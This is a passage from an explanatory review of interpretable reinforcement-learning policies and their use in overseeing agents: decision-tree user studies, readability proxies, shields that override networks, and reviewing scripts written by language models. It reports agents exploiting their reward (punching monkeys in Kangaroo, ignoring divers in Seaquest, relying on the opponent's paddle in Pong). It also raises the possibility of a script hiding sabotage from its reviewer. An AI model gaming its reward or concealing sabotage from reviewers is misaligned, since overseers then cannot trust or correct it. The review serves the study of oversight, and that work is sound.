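Anyone who can compare decimals will get this right, but they will not learn whether a ghost is nearby or why the tree chooses action 7, because the features have no names. High accuracy on this task would show that people can follow one path through a tree, not that they understand the whole policy.

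The researchers also tested only the decision tree, which they chose partly because it gave the clearest rules, so the study cannot show that people read trees better than other policies. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes almost the same study with 30 participants, all trained in reinforcement learning. The two papers share much of their text, so they are probably not independent evidence.

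In another part of the ReShap study, participants watch clips of the tree and the original network playing and rate how much they trust each, which they can do without reading the tree. Lipton points out that people may feel more at ease with a model they understand even if that understanding serves no obvious purpose, so higher trust does not necessarily mean better predictions.

Someone who reads a tree correctly may still mispredict the agent if the tree only explains a network that chooses the actions. On LunarLander, one of ReShap's trees matched its DQN's action in 78% of states, so a person who followed the tree correctly would be wrong about the network's action in the other 22%. This problem doesn't arise if the tree itself controls the agent.

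### How much the names contribute

If the named inputs in ReShap's LunarLander trees were replaced with $F_1$, $F_2$ and so on, the trees would have the same number of tests and take the same work to follow. But a reader could no longer connect each test to something the craft is doing.

A test can use familiar feature names and still not make sense. In one experiment, Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize. The rule is to apply 27 units 39 days after planting, 35 units after 45 days and 54 units after 80 days. INTERPRETER's program always gives the same amounts as the rule, but it uses five tests on differences between features. One test checks whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5.

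The words in that test are all familiar, but nitrogen minus days is not an obviously meaningful quantity. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relies on sensible features, but confirming this is easier than predicting how much fertiliser the program will apply on a given day. The expert's sentence is much easier to read than the program, although the two behave identically in the test.

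Readers can also infer too much from a number because of the name attached to it. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. A reader who considered only the feature's name and the sign of its weight could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Measuring readability by time and size

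User studies are expensive, and the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies, too many to test on people. They instead used the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program.

Every policy was first rewritten as plain Python, with each operation written out in sequence. Without this step, the measurements mostly reflect the software. A line such as `policy.predict(s)` has the same length whether the policy has nine weights or nine thousand, and a library may do thousands of multiplications at once. Before the rewriting, policies of the same class got nearly the same scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

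In the INTERPRETER paper, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs and 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library. This difference comes from the software, and a person would not find the tests three times as hard to follow in the library version. The neural networks took 466 microseconds in a different library, so their times are not directly comparable with either figure.

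After the rewriting, trees did better than networks on time but not always on size. No class of policy offered the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task. By both measures, a small network was best on LunarLander and a tree was best on Pong.

Kohler and colleagues also compared their measures with verification time. For each task, they generated 500 random questions about whether a policy could choose certain actions in a certain region of states. For LunarLander, a question might be whether the craft ever pushes towards the ground when it is already low. They counted only the questions for which the solver proved that the policy could not choose those actions in that region. Verification time grew roughly exponentially as policies became larger and slower.

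This experiment covered only neural networks, because trees need different verification software. It suggests that both measures indicate how hard a network is for a solver to analyse, but it does not show that they indicate how hard a policy is for a person to read, or that they correctly rank trees against networks.

Kohler and colleagues also argue that their measures agree with earlier findings. Trees score better on the time measure, as they did in the user studies. Networks sometimes score better on the size measure, which fits Lipton's point about compact networks and deep trees. But this comparison is a weak test if a result in either direction can count as agreement. The finding that the measures fail without rewriting is stronger, because people do respond differently to small and large trees.

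Both substitutes also leave out important parts of human reading. A processor can multiply two decimals about as easily as compare them, while most people can compare 0.02 with 0 at a glance but need pen and paper for 30.830 × 0.02. Writing `position` and `velocity` instead of `s[0]` and `s[1]` makes the MountainCar program easier to read but adds 24 bytes, so it scores worse on the size measure. Loops are another difficulty, because the number of operations written out can change from one state to the next.

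Simpler measures have similar problems. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) assumes that limiting a tree's depth is enough to make it simulatable, but a user study would need to test that. Ranking policies by parameter count can also be misleading. For MountainCar, Dahlin and colleagues trained a soft tree of depth 5 with 190 parameters and an ordinary tree of depth 8 with 446. A person can work out the ordinary tree's action with at most eight comparisons, whereas the soft tree gives some weight to both branches at every test, so a reader may need to calculate 31 weighted sums.

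### Using a language model as the reader

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024) proposed a substitute closer to human reading, in which a language model explains the policy. One way to score the explanation is to have another model rebuild the program from it alone, then compare how the two programs behave. For example, "the paddle follows the ball" omits that the Pong program described earlier aims ahead of the ball. A program rebuilt from that explanation might follow only the ball's current height and score much worse.

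This approach could detect short but confusing code, which a byte count would miss. Kohler and colleagues object that querying a language model is too inefficient for experiments as large as theirs. A more serious problem is that the model may already have information about the task from its training. When they introduced INTERPRETER, they suspected that language models' explanations of INSIGHT's equations drew mostly on prior information about the games rather than on the equations themselves. Similarly, a model that can identify the game as Pong could reconstruct a good policy from a poor explanation.

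*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) likewise warns that language models used to predict another model's outputs can bypass the explanations they receive. Researchers could check for this by giving the model the task and the variable names without the policy's code. If it predicts the actions as well as it does with the code, its score is weak evidence of how readable the code is. They could also replace the variable names with neutral ones to see how much the score depends on the original names, but a lower score would be hard to interpret because human readers rely on names too.

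## What readable policies offer for overseeing autonomous agents

An overseer can use a readable policy without understanding all of it. Sometimes a single odd test in the policy shows that an agent relies on the wrong information, and changing one line fixes it. A small verified policy can also override a neural network that nobody can read. Researchers have tried these uses mostly in games and simulators.

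### Finding the wrong cue in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a fault in Pong agents by reading a decision tree. Their system, SCoBots, takes a list of the objects on the screen and computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to act on these relations, and VIPER copies the network into a tree.

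In the Pong state examined, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. This works because the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

Delfosse and colleagues then ran their agents in a version of the game where the opponent keeps playing but its paddle is hidden. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural networks that play from pixels fell to about the level of random play. The SCoBots had averaged 17.2 in the normal game, compared with 14.6 for a human player, so nobody could have predicted their drop from those scores.

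Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the weakness in the pixel networks either. They marked both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible, but they don't show how the network uses each object. Reading the tree suggested an experiment that exposed the same weakness in the networks.

INTERPRETER's Pong program relies on the opponent much less. Here it is in shortened form, with rescaled positions and with heights counted from the top of the screen:

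```
if player.y - ball.y <= -0.59:
    if ball.x <= -0.61:                 up
    elif player.y - ball.y <= -0.81:    down
    else:                               stay
elif ball.x <= 0.05:
    if enemy.y <= 0.25:                 down
    else:                               up
elif ball.x - ball.y > -0.20 and player.y - ball.y > -0.43:

up
else:                                   stay
```

Kohler and colleagues point out that one of the program's six conditional tests uses the height of the opponent's paddle. The program reaches that test only when the ball is roughly in the opponent's half, and it then moves down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. Its use of this cue is still suspicious, but it would be wrong to say that the program follows the other paddle.

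Reading a policy can also reveal a fault in the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' tree showed that the agent had learned to punch monkeys.

### Editing a policy by hand

Kohler and colleagues repaired the Pong program by replacing `enemy.y` with `ball.y`. The edited program did about as well as before in the normal game, and it no longer did worse when the opponent stood still after each return. Delfosse and colleagues had fixed their agents by removing the opponent from the inputs and retraining. The retrained agents averaged 17.5 and could also play against a hidden opponent.

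In Seaquest, the manual tells players to rescue divers, but the agents earn their reward by shooting enemies. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. These figures measure rescues, not the game's score. The line also has a side effect visible in the code. While its condition holds, none of the later lines run, so the submarine neither fires nor dodges on its way up. The name `diver_0`, however, does not show whether the diver is on board or still in the water, so an editor has to know how the software encodes the inputs.

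In Tennis, single programs of up to 64 nodes could not match the network, so Kohler and colleagues made a larger change. They extracted two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and wrote a test to choose between them. The combination outperformed single programs of 32 and 64 nodes.

Changing the reward is less predictable than editing the policy. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the agent's distance to the next two flags, to encourage it to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so they had to reward speed as well. An edit to a program can also go wrong, but the person making it knows which states it affects directly. The edit can still lead the agent into new states later in the episode, so the whole policy needs testing again, and any earlier proof no longer applies. VESPA automates a related kind of repair by retraining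 a tree near the states where its proof failed.

### A small policy that overrides a network

A shield lets a network choose actions but steps in when a choice could be dangerous. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, combine a network $f$ and a shield $g$ into one policy:

$$h(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\phi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

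Here $\phi$ is an invariant, a set of safe states that the shield never leaves. $P^{\#}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. If all of them are in $\phi$, the agent takes the network's action, and otherwise it takes the shield's. Either way the next state is in $\phi$, so nobody has to verify the network.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the car keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step, and from there even braking cannot prevent a collision. Position 5 at that speed is therefore outside $\phi$, so the shield brakes at position 3, while there is still room.

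Anderson and colleagues' shields use linear tests to choose among linear formulas, much like an oblique tree with a formula in each leaf. Their method, REVEL, adapts PROPEL's loop but also requires each new program to be a provably safe shield. A fixed shield can be too cautious. In a cruise-control task, the fixed shield slowed the car early, while REVEL's policy closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

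The table compares safety violations per training run for two methods without a shield. DDPG is a standard method for continuous actions, and CPO is designed to limit violations. The last column gives the share of REVEL's training time spent updating the shield.

| Task | DDPG | CPO | REVEL time on shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Second obstacle course | 96 | 119 | 83% |
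| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rule on eight of ten tasks, whereas REVEL was proven to avoid violations during and after training. REVEL also roughly matched or outperformed DDPG on seven tasks. But Anderson and colleagues had to write the initial shield and a worst-case model of each environment by hand, and the guarantee depends on that model.

A shield is not necessarily readable. Rieder and colleagues start from a table that lists the allowed actions in every state. A model checker computes the risk of each action, which is the chance of an eventual violation if the agent then takes the safest available actions. The shield blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

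One decision tree then sorts states by whether all, some or none of their actions meet the limit, or whether a violation has already happened. A second tree shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state. If someone asks why the shield blocked an action, a diagram shows the most likely paths from that action to a violation. On one Frozen Lake map, for example, the shield blocks a move north because the paths in the diagram have a combined probability of 8%, above the 7.5% limit.

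For a highway with three lanes and variable speed, the shield's table has 232,216 entries, while a single tree for the same shield has 555 nodes. If the tree is split into two levels, a reader needs the first tree, which has 57 nodes, and one second-level tree, which averages 45. The split hardly helps when the speed is fixed, because the single tree then has only 18 nodes. Rieder and colleagues use tree size as their measure of readability and leave a user study to future work. The trees depend on people supplying useful tests, such as one based on the distance to the nearest hole.

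The risk limit applies to each action separately, so it does not cap the risk of a whole episode. An agent that took ten independent risks of 7.5% would fail 54% of the time. An overseer can learn from the trees what the agent cannot do, provided the model is right, but not why the network prefers one allowed action to another.

### Replacing a network or only explaining it

As with ReShap's trees, a tree that only explains a network describes the agent accurately only in states where the tree and the network agree. Editing such a tree also does not change the agent's behavior.

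A decision tree and its neural network can disagree often, even when the tree performs well. In the game RoadRunner, one of Qian and Zhao's trees chose the same action as its DQN in only 54.7% of states, yet it scored slightly higher than the DQN. The tree's good score is therefore not evidence that it describes the network. In MsPacman, by contrast, a logistic regression chose the same action as a PPO network in 82.9% of states but scored badly.

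An explanatory tree can nearly always agree with the neural policy yet differ on the actions that matter most, as the 19-state example showed. It can still suggest what to test, as in Pong.

Microscope AI, a proposal associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, would keep the network from acting. People would train a model to predict some part of the world, study its internals to find out what it has learned, and make decisions themselves.

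| Arrangement | What acts | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The tree or program | Anything in its text |
| Explanation | The network | The tree, where it agrees with the network |
| Shield | The network, within limits | The list of blocked actions, if the model is right |
| Microscope AI | People | Whatever they can confirm for themselves |

Policy extraction is similar to microscope AI in that the network can go unused after the extracted policy has been trained from it. But extraction produces a rule that acts without a person making each decision. A reader of INTERPRETER's Pong program learns when the paddle moves, but not what the network learned about how the ball bounces. Microscope AI would need methods for finding that kind of knowledge, and copying a network's actions does not provide them.

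### Language-model agents

Many of today's agents are language models that read documents, run commands and edit files on open-ended tasks. A decision tree needs a fixed list of named inputs, which these agents lack. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Almost none will ever occur, but these agents still do not keep returning to a small set of similar states, as a running robot does. A tree could branch on whether a web page requests a password, but another system would have to read the page to determine this.

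*ATLAS* (2026) presents a method that turns recordings of an agent's work into a readable automaton, a diagram of states and transitions like the state machines described earlier. In the case study, the agent was a language model that looked for security holes in 12 vulnerable machines. The automaton shows decision points, successful routes and loops in which the agent keeps failing. It explains the agent's recorded runs but does not replace the agent, which may act differently on a new machine.

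Other projects produce policies that can act without the language model, but only for narrower jobs. *Program Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to write and refine programs for 27 control tasks. The programs' normalised scores averaged 0.728, higher than PPO's, and stronger language models produced better programs. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a policy for working with unfamiliar partners. A language model writes one tree to predict the partner's actions and another to choose the agent's response, then translates both into code.

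*Trace2Policy* (2026) covers a task closer to office work, handling appeals such as disputes over damaged packaging. A language model turned records of expert decisions into 62 rules. When run as Python code with no language-model calls, the rules scored 79.6%, 77.3% and 76.8% on three benchmarks from the business. They imitate human experts rather than a language-model agent. None of these projects produced a tree or program that could take over an agent's open-ended work.

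### Letting only the program act

A developer can instead ask a language model for a new program for each job, have people and software check it, and let only the program act. Code to Control works this way but without the review step. Suppose a company wants to sort its invoices into folders. A language model that acts directly chooses each command as it goes, so a reviewer cannot see the full list in advance. If the model writes a 40-line script, the reviewer can see every file operation before any of them runs and test the script on copies of old invoices.

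Software can also check that the script never deletes a file or opens a network connection. This is harder in Python because a program can build and run new code, but the checker can reject programs that do so. These checks still leave several problems open.

A readable policy does not reveal its author's intentions. If a script skips a check for one supplier, a reviewer can see the line but cannot tell whether it is a sensible exception, a mistake or sabotage. A reviewer who understands every line can still remove it, while one who relies on tests may never try that supplier and so may miss the skipped check.

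The Atari programs in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments also depend on separate software to find the objects in each frame, and reviewing a program does not cover that software's mistakes. These mistakes are not always serious. When Delfosse and colleagues made their object detector miss 5% of objects and added small errors to the positions, neural agents that used the object lists still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. Missing inputs can be worse, and Kohler and colleagues note that no policy can learn to respond to the oxygen bar in Seaquest if the list of objects leaves it out.

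The specification can also be incomplete. A script for the office robot in Manganaris and colleagues' example could satisfy every written rule and still put confidential invoices in a folder that the whole company can open.

Reviewing a policy by reading it becomes less practical as the program gets longer. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the 40-line script in 12 minutes but would need 50 hours for 10,000 lines. If the program calls a language model for difficult cases, the reviewer cannot tell from the code what will happen in those cases.

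A shield could limit at least some actions of a language model that acts directly. The effect of deleting a file is easy to predict, so software can block deletions outside one folder. Listing every state that might follow an email is much harder, because the result depends on what the recipient does.

### The argument over readable agents

Supporters of readable policies argue that scores can hide what an agent has learned. Delfosse and colleagues call such methods "critical to uncover and mitigate potential misalignments of AI systems", and their Pong result is good evidence that reading a policy can help. *ATLAS* makes a similar argument about language-model agents, whose usual evaluations give "limited insight into the strategies employed by the agent".

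The main objection to readable policies concerns scale. Manganaris and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that methods that scale with data and computing power "tend to outperform those that rely on explicitly incorporating human knowledge". Readable policies rely on a good deal of human knowledge, including named inputs, grammars and hand-written models. Manganaris and colleagues still want guarantees, but they want to get them by applying formal methods to the networks themselves. The objection is strong against replacing a general agent with a decision tree, but much weaker against using a shield to block a few dangerous actions or a script to do one routine job.

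Correct specifications are hard to write, even for small systems, so Anderson and colleagues warn that "inexpert users may feel an unwarranted sense of security". Someone who sees the word "verified" may supervise an agent less closely, even if the proof covers the wrong property. Delfosse and colleagues add that a malicious user could edit a readable agent to make it harmful, though they expect its readability to help others notice the change.
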